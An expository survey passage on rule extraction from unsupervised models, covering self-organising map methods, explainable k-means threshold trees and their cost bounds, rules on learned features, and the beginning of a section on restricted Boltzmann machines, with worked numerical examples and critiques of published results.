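# Extracting symbolic rules from unsupervised and reinforcement-learning models

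## Rules from a self-organising map

A self-organising map is a neural network that arranges examples on a flat grid so that similar examples land close together. Teuvo Kohonen introduced it, and analysts use it mainly to look at data with too many measurements per example to plot. The map shows roughly where one group stops and the next begins, but not which measurements separate them. To find those, an analyst has to study the map by eye or extract rules from the numbers behind it. Rule extraction means producing readable rules, such as if-then statements, that describe a model after its training.

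### How the map is trained

The grid consists of units, and every unit holds a weight vector: a list of numbers as long as the input, one for each feature. On a map of flowers, each unit therefore describes an imaginary flower. Training presents the examples one at a time and repeats two steps. The algorithm first looks for the best-matching unit, the one whose weight vector w lies nearest to the example x in Euclidean distance, √Σ(xᵢ − wᵢ)². It then moves that unit and its neighbours on the grid towards the example:

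new w = w + η · h · (x − w)

Here η is the learning rate, which falls during training, and h sets the neighbourhood. In the simplest version, h is 1 for units near the best match and 0 for the others. In smoother versions, h decreases along a bell curve with distance from the best match. With η = 0.5 and h = 1, a neighbouring unit at (2.0, 0.5) moves to (1.7, 0.35) when the example is (1.4, 0.2).

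The neighbourhood shrinks during training until only the best-matching unit moves. By then, adjacent units have moved together many times, so their weights are similar and the flat grid keeps some of the layout of the original space. Training uses no class labels. The grid can distort data whose shape doesn't fit well on a flat surface, and any rules read off the map will reflect that distortion.

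### How the U-matrix shows borders

Units are evenly spaced on the grid even when their weight vectors are far apart, so the grid alone does not show the borders between groups. Alfred Ultsch's U-matrix (unified distance matrix) shows these borders by recording the distance between the weight vectors of each pair of adjacent units. It also gives each unit a value that summarises its distances to its neighbours.

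Take four units in a row, with two features each and weight vectors (1.0, 1.0), (1.3, 1.4), (4.3, 5.4) and (4.9, 6.2). The distances between neighbours are 0.5, 5.0 and 1.0. Each inner unit takes the mean of the distances on its two sides, and each end unit copies the only distance it has. The U-matrix then has seven entries:

| Unit 1 | 1 to 2 | Unit 2 | 2 to 3 | Unit 3 | 3 to 4 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
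| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.75 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The ridge in the middle marks the border between two clusters, one made up of units 1 and 2 and the other of units 3 and 4. On a two-dimensional map, the same calculation produces a landscape with valleys for clusters and ridges for borders. The SOM Toolbox function *som_umat.m* (2015) computes the matrix, which according to its documentation has 2n − 1 entries along a side of n units. By default, the function takes the median of the surrounding distances, which in a single row is the same as the mean.

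### From a border to a threshold

In 2006 Malone, McGarry and colleagues, in *Data Mining using Rule Extraction from Kohonen Self-Organising Maps*, automated the step from this landscape to if-then rules. Theirs is white-box extraction, which means that it reads the model's internal numbers, in this case the trained weights. (Anyone following their own four-unit illustration should know that its formula has a slipped index: the expression printed for unit 2 belongs to unit 3.)

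The method starts by looking for ridges. On their hexagonal grid an inner unit has six neighbours. The algorithm takes the unit together with two of the six as a candidate piece of border and computes a boundary difference value:

BDV = (M_L − M_O) / R_O

M_L is the mean U-matrix value of the three candidate border units, and M_O is the mean of the four remaining neighbours. R_O is the range of those four values (largest minus smallest). If the candidates have the values 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 and the others have 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, the boundary difference value is (0.9 − 0.2) / 0.2 = 3.5. The algorithm keeps the choice with the highest value among the fifteen ways to choose two neighbours out of six.

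Dividing by the range gives a higher score to a ridge that stands out from even surroundings. A low ridge in a very flat region can therefore outscore a much higher one in an uneven region, and the formula is undefined when the four remaining neighbours are equal. Van Heerden (2017) later restated the formula slightly differently in *Self-Organizing Feature Maps for Exploratory Data Analysis and Data Mining*. That version averages the distances from the central unit to the two chosen neighbours and leaves out the central unit's own value, so anyone implementing the method has to choose between the two.

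Once every unit has a value, the algorithm starts a border at the unit with the highest value and keeps extending it through the adjoining unit with the next highest value until the border is complete. It draws more borders until they separate as many areas as there are classes, so one border is enough for two clusters.

To choose features, the algorithm next builds a separate U-matrix for each one, using only that feature's weights, and traces borders on it in the same way. If a feature's border lies within a user-set error threshold of a border of the whole map, the feature counts as important for that border. The algorithm discards the other features.

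To find the threshold, the algorithm lays the matched border over the plane of the feature's actual weights and averages the values of the units along it. In the four-unit example, if the border takes in units 2 and 3, where the first feature has the values 1.3 and 4.3, the threshold is 2.8. One side of the border gets the condition "below 2.8" and the other "2.8 or above". Averaging also loses detail, because a feature may vary a good deal along a border, and a single threshold cannot represent a border that runs diagonally to the feature's axis.

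For the iris data, 150 flowers of three species with the length and width of petals and sepals, Malone and colleagues print these rules:

- IF petal length < 2.8 AND petal width < 0.75 THEN setosa
- IF petal length > 2.8 AND petal length < 5 THEN versicolor
- IF petal length > 5 THEN virginica

The rules use only petal length and width, dropping the two sepal measurements, and anyone with a ruler can apply them. No rule covers a petal exactly 5 long, or a short petal that is 0.75 wide or more. The accompanying results also list two rules for virginica, covering 25 flowers each, but the printed set has only one.

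### What the accuracy figures measure

Malone and colleagues ran the method on three data sets and compared the rules' answers with the known classes.

| Data set | Examples | Features | Classes | Rule accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 150 | 4 | 3 | 95.3% |
| Lung cancer | 32 | 56 | 3 | 71.9% |
| Monks | 124 | 6 | 2 | 61.3% |

These figures compare the rules with class labels that the map was not trained on, so they do not measure fidelity, the agreement between the rules and the model they describe. A rule set could reproduce the map's borders perfectly and still score badly because the map had grouped the examples by something other than class. Rules that misplace one of the map's borders can also score better by chance, if they fall closer to the true border between classes.

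The authors use this distinction to defend the weaker results. They argue that the rules represent the map accurately, and that where the map fails to separate the classes, the rules reproduce the failure. They cite the lung cancer map, where most examples of the third class lie in the top left corner but small groups appear at the top right and bottom right, so no single border around the top left corner could enclose the whole class.

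The Monks data support this defence more than its authors claimed. The data describe imaginary robots by six features, and the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *MONK's Problems* (1992) page lists three classification problems over those features. The 124 examples appear to be the first problem's training set, since their number matches the size given in *R/data.R*, the documentation of an R package that includes it. In that problem, a robot is a monk if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. The extracted rules use head shape, held object and whether the robot wears a tie. With the data set's usual numbering, one rule classifies a robot as a monk if its head is round and it holds a sword.

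The rules leave out body shape and jacket colour, which are needed to tell whether a robot is a monk. Over all 432 possible robots, the three features the rules do use carry no information about the class. Whatever their values, a third of the robots have matching head and body shapes and a quarter of the rest have red jackets, so exactly half are monks, and rules based on these features alone would be right half the time. The score of 61.3%, or 76 of 124, can come from chance patterns in the sample, particularly if each region of the map was labelled with the class more common there. The poor result is therefore no evidence that the extraction failed. The map groups robots that look alike, but being a monk depends mostly on whether head and body shape match, which overall similarity does not capture.

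Malone and colleagues' defence of the lung cancer result is weaker. They argue that 71.9% is close to a ceiling of 77%, the best published accuracy they know of. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Lung Cancer* (1992) page describes the 77% as "strongly biased" and lists later results for three methods of 62.5%, 59.4% and 53.1%. Compared with these, 71.9% looks too good, probably because the rules were not tested on new patients. The numbers of examples that the rules cover add up to the whole of each data set, 32 in this case, and Malone and colleagues describe no separate test set. With 56 features and only 32 patients, some features will match any grouping by chance. The rules use four of the features, but nobody can judge whether they make medical sense because the donors of the data never disclosed what the features measure.

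The rules therefore plausibly mirror the map, but Malone and colleagues did not measure how closely. They could have done so easily by finding each example's best-matching unit, noting which side of the borders it lies on, and counting how often the rules put the example in the same area. They had everything they needed for this check, which requires no class labels.

### Objections and other routes

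The method stops drawing borders when it has one area per class, so someone must also supply the number of classes. Van Heerden therefore classifies it as supervised, even though the map itself learns without labels. He expects it to be slow when there are many features, because each needs its own border search, and to give erratic results where ridges are faint or broken. As of 2017 he knew of no independent analysis of the method or comparison with others, and he left it out of his own experiments.

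Those experiments covered two other ways of getting rules from a map. SIG*, which Ultsch developed in 1991, first groups the units into clusters and scores how significant each feature is for each cluster. It then gives each cluster a rule made of value ranges for its most significant features, and adds conditions where rules overlap. HybridSOM, which van Heerden proposed, trains an ordinary rule learner on the trained map's weight vectors as if they were data. He compared both with CN2 and C4.5, two established learners that work directly on labelled examples, and found that the map-based methods generally classified worse. SIG* produced very large, highly redundant rule sets and left some examples unclassified, while HybridSOM's rules were short but too crude. He advises against extracting rules from a map when the data set is small or moderate, or when classification accuracy matters most.

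Accuracy is a fair test for someone who wants a classifier, but it is irrelevant to someone who wants to understand a map. A simpler approach that suits this second purpose well is to treat the map's clusters as classes and learn rules that predict them. *Interpretation of self-organizing maps with fuzzy rules* (2000) describes this approach. An unsupervised method marks out regions of the map, and a supervised learner then finds fuzzy rules for them, whose conditions can hold to a degree. The learner's error in predicting the clusters directly measures the rules' fidelity.

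Later work on maps often cites *Rule extraction from self-organizing networks* (Hammer, Rechtien and colleagues, 2002) as a precedent, though the title is slightly misleading. The network is a relative of the self-organising map that learns from labelled examples. It places a few prototypes per class while learning a relevance weight for each feature. *Relevance learning for mental disease classification* (Hammer, Rechtien and colleagues, 2005) explains how the extraction works. The most relevant feature goes at the root of a decision tree. The algorithm cuts that feature's scale between consecutive prototypes, ignoring those that lie closer together than average. It then moves on to the next most relevant feature, and continues until nearly all the examples in a branch share a class. The tree needs no further training.

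Extracting a tree reduced accuracy in their test on 334 psychotherapy patients, each described by 28 questionnaire scores. One task was to predict the result of a standard questionnaire for borderline personality disorder. With one prototype per class, the network was right for 72% of held-out patients and the extracted tree for 67%. With two prototypes, the figures were 71% and 64%. A second task was to predict the therapists' own diagnoses, and there the trees scored 68% and 67%, three points below the network in each case. Therapists had diagnosed 32% of the patients as borderline, so answering "not borderline" every time would also have scored about 68%. These trees may still describe the network well, but the network itself predicted the diagnoses only slightly better than that baseline.

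### Interval rules for single units

In *Rule Extraction from a Kohonen Self-Organising Map for Equipment Condition Assessment*, Shapovalova, Mazhara and colleagues (2026) write rules for individual map units instead of using borders. They aim to recognise a machine's operating state from a signal over time, but their experiment uses noisy artificial curves rather than machine data. The curves are the upper arcs of a circle, an ellipse and a parabola, with shapes chosen to be as similar as possible. Each signal consists of 100 values, and the map is a grid of 10 by 10 units.

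The extraction first finds the best-matching unit for every signal in the data set. For each unit that matches at least one signal, it records the smallest and largest values of the matching signals at each of the 100 positions. Each pair of values becomes an interval condition, and the unit's class name becomes the rule's conclusion. For example, a rule might have the form "if the first value lies in one interval, the second in another, and so on, then the curve is an ellipse".

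A rule with a hundred conditions is unwieldy, so Shapovalova and colleagues remove the positions where the three curves differ by less than a set threshold. They write the remaining conditions in CLIPS, a language for expert systems (programs that draw conclusions by applying stored if-then rules). Their printed rule for an ellipse has 50 conditions. The first two are that the first value lies between 2.277 and 2.357 and the second between 2.321 and 2.401.

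The class names do not come from the map. A multilayer perceptron, an ordinary supervised network, learned from labelled curves which clusters belong to which shape, and the extraction takes this assignment as given. The rules therefore describe a pair of networks, of which only the first learned without labels. The full results, in per cent of curves correctly classified, are these:

| Classifier | Noise factor 10 | Noise factor 20 | Noise factor 30 | Noise factor 40 |
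|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 99 | 98 | 95 | 90 |
| Rules, 50 conditions | 98 | 96 | 93 | 89 |
| Rules, 40 conditions | 96 | 92 | 88 | 82 |
| Rules, 30 conditions | 96 | 91 | 86 | 80 |

In Shapovalova and colleagues' table, accuracy rises with the number of conditions, although they write that it declines. Rules with 50 conditions are one or two points less accurate than the network (one to three according to the abstract), rules with 40 are three to eight points less accurate, and rules with 30 are three to ten points less accurate. The pattern in the table is to be expected, because each condition removed makes a rule easier to satisfy, so curves of the wrong shape begin to pass.

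These figures are also accuracies against the true shape, but they include the network's own accuracy, so they can be used to set limits on fidelity if all the rows refer to the same test curves. At the lowest noise, the network is wrong on 1% of the curves and the 50-condition rules on 2%, so the two agree on at least 97%. At the highest noise with 30 conditions, the errors are 10% and 20%, so the agreement is between 70% and 90%. Malone and colleagues give no accuracy for the map itself, so the fidelity of their rules can't be estimated this way.

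Shapovalova and colleagues trained the map on 100 curves, an average of one per unit. If the rules came from the same curves, many of the intervals have minimums and maximums based on only a few curves. A new curve of the same shape can then fall outside an interval at a single position and fail the whole rule.

The rules also become harder to read. The iris rules contain five conditions in total, while a map of 100 units, with a rule of 50 conditions for each, could need as many as 5,000. An engineer could read the one rule that fired to see why the system gave a particular answer, but could hardly read the whole set to learn how the map divides up the signals.

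## Rules for k-means clusters, and what they cost

K-means describes a data set by k points, called centres, and puts each example in the cluster of its nearest centre. The user chooses k, and training needs no labels. The trained model is a list of centres, without the grid that connects the units of a self-organising map. Its rules can be much shorter than the fifty-condition rules for single map units. If a threshold tree (a decision tree in which every split compares one feature with one number) has one leaf per cluster, no rule needs more than k − 1 conditions, however many features there are. Fitting the clusters to such a tree usually makes them worse, and computer scientists have worked out fairly exactly by how much.

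### What k-means and k-medians minimise

Write c(x) for the centre nearest to an example x. The k-means method looks for the k centres that minimise the sum of squared straight-line distances:

Σ ‖x − c(x)‖²

The related k-medians problem adds up the absolute differences feature by feature and does not square them:

Σ ‖x − c(x)‖₁

The best centre for a k-means cluster is the mean of its examples, and the best centre for a k-medians cluster is their median on each feature. An example that lies 10 units from its centre along one feature adds 10 to the k-medians cost and 100 to the k-means cost. A rule that sends even a few examples to a distant centre can therefore make a k-means clustering much worse.

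Finding the best centres for k-means is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The usual method, Lloyd's algorithm, assigns each example to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its examples, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

### Slanted borders and straight cuts

Here are twelve examples with two features, x and y, in three clusters:

| Cluster | Examples | Centre |
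|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2), (1, 2), (3, 2), (2, 1), (2, 3) | (2, 2) |
| B | (4, 4), (3, 4), (5, 4), (4, 3), (4, 5) | (4, 4) |
| C | (9, 1), (9, 3) | (9, 2) |

The k-means cost is 4 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C, or 10 in total. A point on the border between A and B is equally far from both centres, so (x − 2)² + (y − 2)² = (x − 4)² + (y − 4)². The squares of x and y cancel, which leaves x + y = 6, a line at 45 degrees to the axes.

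The border between two k-means centres is perpendicular to the line that joins them. It runs parallel to an axis only if the centres differ in a single feature, which rarely happens in real data. With more features, the border is a flat surface whose equation includes a weight for every feature on which the centres differ, and each cluster may have up to k − 1 such borders. If x is a person's age and y their weight, the condition "x + y < 6" adds years to kilograms, which few readers could interpret.

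A threshold tree avoids such sums by comparing one feature with one number at each split, but no single cut separates A from B. The cut x ≤ 3 puts (3, 4), which belongs to B, on A's side. Moving the cut to x ≤ 2.5 corrects this but puts (3, 2), which belongs to A, on B's side. Cuts on y have the same problem.

### Cutting off as few examples as possible

Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, gave the first algorithm that builds such a tree with a guarantee on its cost. They named it Iterative Mistake Minimization (IMM), and it works as follows:

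1. Run an ordinary clustering algorithm and label each example with its nearest centre.
2. Consider every cut, on every feature, that leaves at least one centre on each side. Count its mistakes, meaning the examples that fall on the other side from their own centre.
3. Make the cut with the fewest mistakes, and ignore the mistaken examples when choosing later cuts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on each side until every leaf contains exactly one centre.

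For the twelve examples, some of the candidates for the first cut are these:

| Cut | Centres separated | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 3 | A from B and C | (3, 4) |
| x ≤ 4 | A and B from C | (5, 4) |
| x ≤ 7 | A and B from C | none |
| y ≤ 2 | A and C from B | (2, 3) and (9, 3) |
| y ≤ 3 | A and C from B | (4, 3) |

The algorithm chooses x ≤ 7. That leaves A and B together, and every remaining cut between them makes at least one mistake. If the algorithm settles the tie in favour of x ≤ 3, the tree gives three rules:

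- IF x ≤ 3 THEN cluster A
- IF x > 3 AND x ≤ 7 THEN cluster B
- IF x > 7 THEN cluster C

The rules do not use y. They assign 11 of the 12 examples to the same clusters as the k-means model, so their fidelity is 11/12. Recomputing the means of the new clusters gives a cost of 12.92, which is 29% higher than the original 10.

Dasgupta and colleagues present the tree as a clustering to use in place of the original one. The method also counts as white-box extraction, because it uses the trained centres to approximate the clusters they define. Fidelity is the relevant measure for someone who wants to describe the existing clusters, and k-means cost is the relevant measure for someone who wants to replace them with the tree's.

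### Where an ordinary decision tree goes wrong

According to *Explainable Evidential Clustering* (2025), the common way to get rules for clusters is to fit a decision tree to the cluster labels and judge the tree by its accuracy on them. Analysts also fit ordinary learners in this way to get rules for maps. The strategy assumes that extractors built for classifiers work on clusters without adjustment.

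Dasgupta and colleagues constructed a data set on which the assumption fails. It has 500 examples close to (−2, 0), 500 close to (2, 0), and two outliers at (−2, v) and (2, v), where v is very large. The best clustering with k = 3 puts each group of 500 in its own cluster and the two outliers together in the third. A threshold tree can reproduce this clustering exactly by first separating the outliers from everything else and then separating the two large groups.

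The standard learner ID3 instead cuts between the crowds first, because at each step it chooses the cut that leaves the least uncertainty about the label, measured as entropy. This cut lowers the average entropy from 1.02 bits to 0.02, since each side has 500 examples of one cluster and only one outlier. Cutting off the outliers first would leave the crowds mixed, with an average entropy of about 1.00. But once the outliers are on different sides, a tree with three leaves can isolate only one of them. The other has to share a leaf with 500 examples at distance v.

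Suppose that v is 100 and the crowds are so tight that their spread adds almost nothing to the k-means cost. The best clustering then has a cost of about 8, because each outlier lies 2 units from their shared centre. The ID3 tree has a cost of about 9,980, and the ratio between the two grows without limit as v increases. Yet the tree puts only one example out of 1,002 in the wrong cluster, so its fidelity is 99.9%. Accuracy on the cluster labels alone would not reveal that one of the three clusters has lost half its members.

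*SpEx* (Argov and Wagner, 2025) traces the failure to the splitting criteria of such learners. It analyses a slightly modified version of CART, another standard tree learner, which uses a different measure of impurity from ID3 and fails on the same data. Its criterion rewards separating pairs of examples from different clusters but has no term for keeping a cluster whole. In the data set above, the cut between the crowds separates 251,000 such pairs, while the cut below the outliers separates only 2,000. The first cut also splits the pair of outliers, which the criterion ignores but IMM counts as a mistake. The cut below the outliers makes no mistakes.

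This is usually not a problem in classification, because a class can occupy several leaves with little harm. Here each cluster gets only one leaf, so the tree can't rejoin the parts of a cluster it has split.

### The price of explainability

For a given k, the price of explainability is the largest possible ratio, over all data sets, of the k-means objective value of the best threshold tree with k leaves to that of the best unrestricted clustering.

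For two clusters, Dasgupta and colleagues proved that some single cut is always within a factor of 2 of the optimum for medians and 4 for means. Their lower bounds are fairly close to these. On some data sets with d features, every cut is worse than the optimum by a factor of at least 2 − 1/d for medians and 3(1 − 1/d)² for means. With ten features, these factors are 1.9 and 2.43.

For more clusters, their upper bound comes from analysing IMM. In k-medians, if the cut at a tree node makes t mistakes, each mistaken example ends up with another centre that was still present at that node, so its cost rises by at most the distance across the box enclosing those centres. Because IMM chooses the cut with the fewest mistakes, a cut halfway between any two neighbouring centres, along any feature, would also have separated at least t examples from their centres. Those examples were already at least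 half the gap away from their centres, so a large box implies a high original cost. Adding up the gaps shows that the extra cost at a node is at most twice the original cost of the examples that reach it along with their centres.

The same example can be counted once at every level of the tree, so for a tree of depth D, the k-medians cost is at most 2D + 1 times the original. The same reasoning gives a looser bound for k-means, a factor of 8Dk + 2, because k-means squares the distances. Since the depth is at most k − 1, the bounds grow linearly with k for k-medians and quadratically for k-means. With five clusters, the factors are at most 9 and 162.

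Dasgupta and colleagues also showed that the increase in error from using a tree must grow with k. They choose k random centres whose features are all −1 or 1, and surround each with d examples made by setting one of its features to 0. Every example then lies close to its centre, and the centres are far apart. In many of the clusters, any cut on a feature separates the example with a 0 on that feature from its centre, and that example ends up in a cluster whose centre is far away. Each level of cuts adds an error comparable to that of the whole original clustering, and separating k centres takes about log k levels. On this data set, the error of any tree with k leaves is therefore larger than that of the original clustering by a factor of at least order log k.

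*The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (Gupta, Pittu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the price for k-medians is at most 1 + H(k − 1), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For five clusters this is 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 3.08, about a third of the earlier guarantee, and for a hundred clusters it is 6.18. The paper also constructs data sets on which every tree has a cost about ln k times the optimum, so nobody can improve the bound by much.

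| | 2020, at most | 2020, at least | 2023, at most | 2023, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-medians | order k | order log k | 1 + H(k − 1) | about ln k |
| k-means | order k² | order log k | order k ln ln k | order k |

Using rules can increase the clustering cost by a much larger factor for k-means. Gupta and colleagues lowered the upper bound on this factor to order k ln ln k, from another group's bound of order k ln k. The lower bound is of order k, because there are known data sets on which any single cut multiplies the cost by that much. The remaining gap is small, since ln ln k is only about 1.9 for a thousand clusters. These bounds leave out constant factors, so they don't give a figure for five clusters. The factor is also smaller when there are few features. Gupta and colleagues cite a bound for d features of k to the power 1 − 2/d, times some logarithmic factors, so with two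 features only the logarithmic factors remain.

A particular data set may have a good tree even if the worst case is bad, but finding the best tree is hard. Gupta and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a tree within a factor of about ½ ln k of the best one, for either objective. They proved this by building data sets in which separating one particular centre from the others amounts to solving the hitting set problem, which is the hard problem of finding the smallest selection of items that contains at least one from every set on a list.

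### Why random cuts do so well

The algorithm behind the 2023 bound for k-medians is simpler than IMM and uses only the centres, not the examples. It picks cuts uniformly at random, keeps a cut only if it separates centres that still share a region, and stops when each centre is alone in its region.

We can see why this works by following a single example, with the data shifted to put that example at the origin. Its nearest centre is at distance 1. In the simplest case, the other k − 1 centres are all at a much larger distance D, each along its own feature. A random cut is more likely to fall in a longer stretch, so the probability that it separates a centre from the example is proportional to the centre's distance. The example ends up with the centre that stays on its side of the cuts the longest.

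With k = 2, the first cut removes the near centre with probability 1/(1 + D), leaving the example at distance D. Otherwise the example stays at distance 1. The expected distance is therefore 2D/(1 + D), which approaches 2 as D grows. With more centres, a cut at any stage may remove the near one. While m far centres remain, the next cut removes the near centre with probability about 1/(mD). Losing it adds about D to the distance, so that stage adds 1/m to the expected distance. These additions sum to H(k − 1) over all stages, and including the original distance of 1 gives the bound 1 + H(k − 1).

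Several research groups had found this argument for centres on separate features. In real data the centres share features, so one cut can remove several at once, and a far centre can even be more likely to remain than a nearer one. Gupta and colleagues proved that such arrangements are never worse than the case with separate features. The bound applies to the average over random trees, and at least one tree must be as good as the average, so some tree always meets it.

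The calculation fails for k-means. Separating a point from its near centre adds D² to the objective, and with k = 2 the expected increase is about D, which is unbounded. Algorithms for k-means therefore draw their cuts from a different distribution, but the increase is still far larger.

*Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, March 2026) describes Algorithmist, a group of language-model agents that propose algorithms, write proofs and review one another's work. Asked for new results on explainable clustering, the agents produced a deterministic method that achieves the k-medians bound of 1 + H(k − 1). The method searches over all relevant trees by dynamic programming and runs in polynomial time if either the number of clusters or the number of features is fixed.

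This makes the result reproducible but does not change the price, and it seems a small step from earlier work. Gupta and colleagues already cite an algorithm that finds the best tree in polynomial time for a fixed number of features, and the best tree can't cost more than the average random one. For a fixed number of clusters, even trying every tree takes polynomial time, because only cuts between neighbouring data values matter.

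The system's privacy result is more useful in practice. Random cuts depend only on the centres, so a tree built from privately chosen centres reveals nothing further about the people in the data. Algorithmist also wrote out a proof for costs that use higher powers of distance, which Gupta and colleagues had announced without details. Kulkarni cautions that he is not a clustering expert, that some of the results may already be known, and that nobody has checked the proofs line by line.

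### Buying lower cost with more leaves

All these bounds assume one leaf per cluster. *ExKMC* (Frost, Moshkovitz and Rashtchian, 2020) lets several leaves carry the same cluster label. It starts from the IMM tree and adds leaves one at a time, up to a number the user sets. At each step it evaluates splits of every leaf, labelling each new leaf with the original centre that best fits its examples, and makes the split that lowers the cost the most.

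To save time, the algorithm measures distances to the original centres instead of recomputing the means after each split. Frost and colleagues call the resulting cost the surrogate cost. It is never lower than the true k-means cost of the tree's clusters, and they prove that it never rises as the tree grows. In their experiments, the two costs usually differed by at most 5 to 10%.

One extra leaf is enough to repair the tree for the twelve examples. The surrogate cost of the three-leaf tree is 14, because (3, 4) now counts its squared distance to A's centre, which is 5, in place of the 1 to its own. Splitting the leaf x ≤ 3 at y ≤ 3 isolates that example, and the algorithm labels the new leaf B. The cost returns to 10 and the fidelity to 100%. Cluster B now has two rules:

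- IF x > 3 AND x ≤ 7 THEN cluster B
- IF x ≤ 3 AND y > 3 THEN cluster B

With more leaves, the straight cuts form a staircase along the slanted border. The user can make the steps as fine as they like, but each step adds a rule to read.

Frost and colleagues tested the method on ten real and two synthetic data sets, with k equal to the number of known classes. With k leaves, the IMM tree's k-means cost was generally 5 to 30% higher than that of standard k-means. With between 2k and 4k leaves, the tree expanded by ExKMC came within 1 to 2% of the standard k-means cost on eleven of the twelve data sets. The exception was CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, where the features were single pixels. The cost there was very high at k leaves, and ExKMC needed about 3.5k leaves to compete with the other tree methods. Frost and colleagues suspect that individual pixels carry too little information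 about which cluster a picture belongs to.

A smaller example used four clusters of messages from internet newsgroups, with words as features. A tree with four leaves used three words to tell the clusters apart. A tree with eight leaves used seven words and matched the topics of the newsgroups better. Someone could still read the larger tree in a minute, and for many uses the better match would justify the extra leaves.

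The measured costs are far below the guaranteed limits. For five clusters, the 2020 theorem allows a k-means tree to cost up to 162 times as much as the original clustering, whereas a typical tree in these experiments cost at most 1.3 times as much. The theorem must also hold for data sets built so that every cut raises the cost, such as the one with random centres of −1s and 1s. Frost and colleagues included that construction among their synthetic data sets. The IMM tree's cost on it was high at first, as predicted, but fell quickly as ExKMC added leaves. They proved that on such data, on the order of k log k leaves are enough to recover the best clustering.

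Ordinary trees did better in these tests than the data set with the two outliers would suggest. CART performed well on many of the real data sets, though its cost was fairly high on two of them and stayed above five times the optimum on a synthetic set adapted from the outlier example. On some data sets, CART agreed with the original clusters more often than ExKMC did, despite its higher cost. Frost and colleagues conclude that one should optimise cost, which is right for someone who will use the tree as the clustering. But for describing the clusters that k-means found, the CART tree was more faithful on those data sets.

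A cost close to that of k-means doesn't guarantee close agreement with its clusters either, so fidelity has to be measured separately. If clusters are diffuse, most of the cost comes from scatter within them, and moving many examples to a neighbouring centre hardly raises the total.

### When the features are learned

In deep clustering, a neural network turns each example into a list of numbers, called a hidden representation, and the examples are clustered using those numbers. Some methods train the network and the clusters together, while others cluster the output of a network that is already trained. Argov and Wagner's experiments include the second kind. They used CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, to represent each picture by 512 numbers, and SBERT, a network for sentences, to represent each newsgroup message by 768. They then ran k-means on these numbers and fitted trees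 with as many leaves as clusters.

They measure agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which compares how two clusterings treat each pair of examples. It equals 1 for identical clusterings and is near 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table reports each tree's fidelity, which is its agreement with the k-means clusters it describes. EMN is a later refinement of IMM that also accounts for how evenly a cut divides the centres. SpEx-Clique is Argov and Wagner's own method, which penalises cuts that separate members of the same cluster and also works for clusterings without centres.

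| Data set | Features | EMN | SpEx-Clique | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 30 measured | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ecoli | 7 measured | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Beans | 16 measured | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Iris | 4 measured | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| MNIST | 512 learned | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Caltech 101 | 512 learned | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 learned | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
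| 20 Newsgroups | 768 learned | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The choice of method hardly matters on measured features, where an ordinary decision tree works well. Every method loses most of its fidelity on learned features, and CART does at best slightly better than guessing on three of the four data sets. The data sets with learned features also have many more features and more clusters than the others, so the table can't show how much of the drop is due to the features being learned.

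Geometry suggests that the learning contributes to the problem. Rotating the axes of a data set leaves all straight-line distances unchanged, so k-means finds the same clusters afterwards. But a threshold tree depends on where the axes point, because each cut uses a single feature. Measured features such as petal length are meaningful and often separate groups, but there is no particular reason for a network's hidden numbers to line up with the differences between clusters. Trees whose cuts combine several features avoid the problem, and Argov and Wagner cite a proof that such trees can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, but each cut is then another weighted sum, which the threshold tree was meant to replace.

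Even a faithful tree on learned features would be hard to read, since a condition such as "hidden number 212 is at most 0.3" means nothing to a reader. *Towards Explainable Deep Clustering for Time Series Data* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to train a simple model to predict the deep model's cluster labels from readable features. A rule might then describe a cluster as series with a high mean and few spikes. This is black-box extraction, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs, and it can be faithful only if the readable features capture the distinctions that the network learned.

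The other remedy is to write the rules on the hidden representations first and translate them afterwards. *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (2026) does this on six data sets. It fits a decision tree to the hidden representations of patients, keeps the leaves that cover at least 1% of the training examples, and translates the resulting rules into rules on the original features. But the tree predicts a known clinical outcome, so the method needs labels, and these tests don't measure how well the translation would work for clusters.

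## Rules from the hidden units of Boltzmann machines and autoencoders

A condition such as "hidden number 212 is at most 0.3" would make sense to a reader who knew what makes that number rise or fall. Some researchers have therefore tried to write a rule for every hidden unit in Boltzmann machines and autoencoders, which learn their hidden units without labels. Each rule describes a hidden unit in terms of the units that feed it.

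### How these networks learn

A restricted Boltzmann machine has a layer of visible units, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units, which hold the features it learns. In the basic version, every unit is either on (1) or off (0). Each visible unit xᵢ has a connection of weight wᵢⱼ to each hidden unit hⱼ, and "restricted" means that there are no connections within a layer. Every combination of visible and hidden values has an energy:

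E(x, h) = −Σ xᵢ wᵢⱼ hⱼ − Σ aᵢ xᵢ − Σ bⱼ hⱼ

The biases aᵢ and bⱼ make single units more or less likely to be on. The probability of a combination is e^(−E) / Z, where Z is the sum of e^(−E) over all combinations, so a low energy means a high probability. A positive weight lowers the energy when both of its units are on, and the two therefore tend to be on together. For a given example, each hidden unit is on with this probability:

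P(hⱼ = 1) = σ(bⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼ xᵢ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the weights to make the training examples more probable. Each weight changes in proportion to the difference between the average of xᵢhⱼ on the training examples and its average on combinations that the machine generates. Computing the second average exactly would require summing over all possible combinations, which is infeasible for an image with hundreds of pixels. The usual shortcut, contrastive divergence, samples hidden values from an example, then visible values from those, and repeats this a few times.

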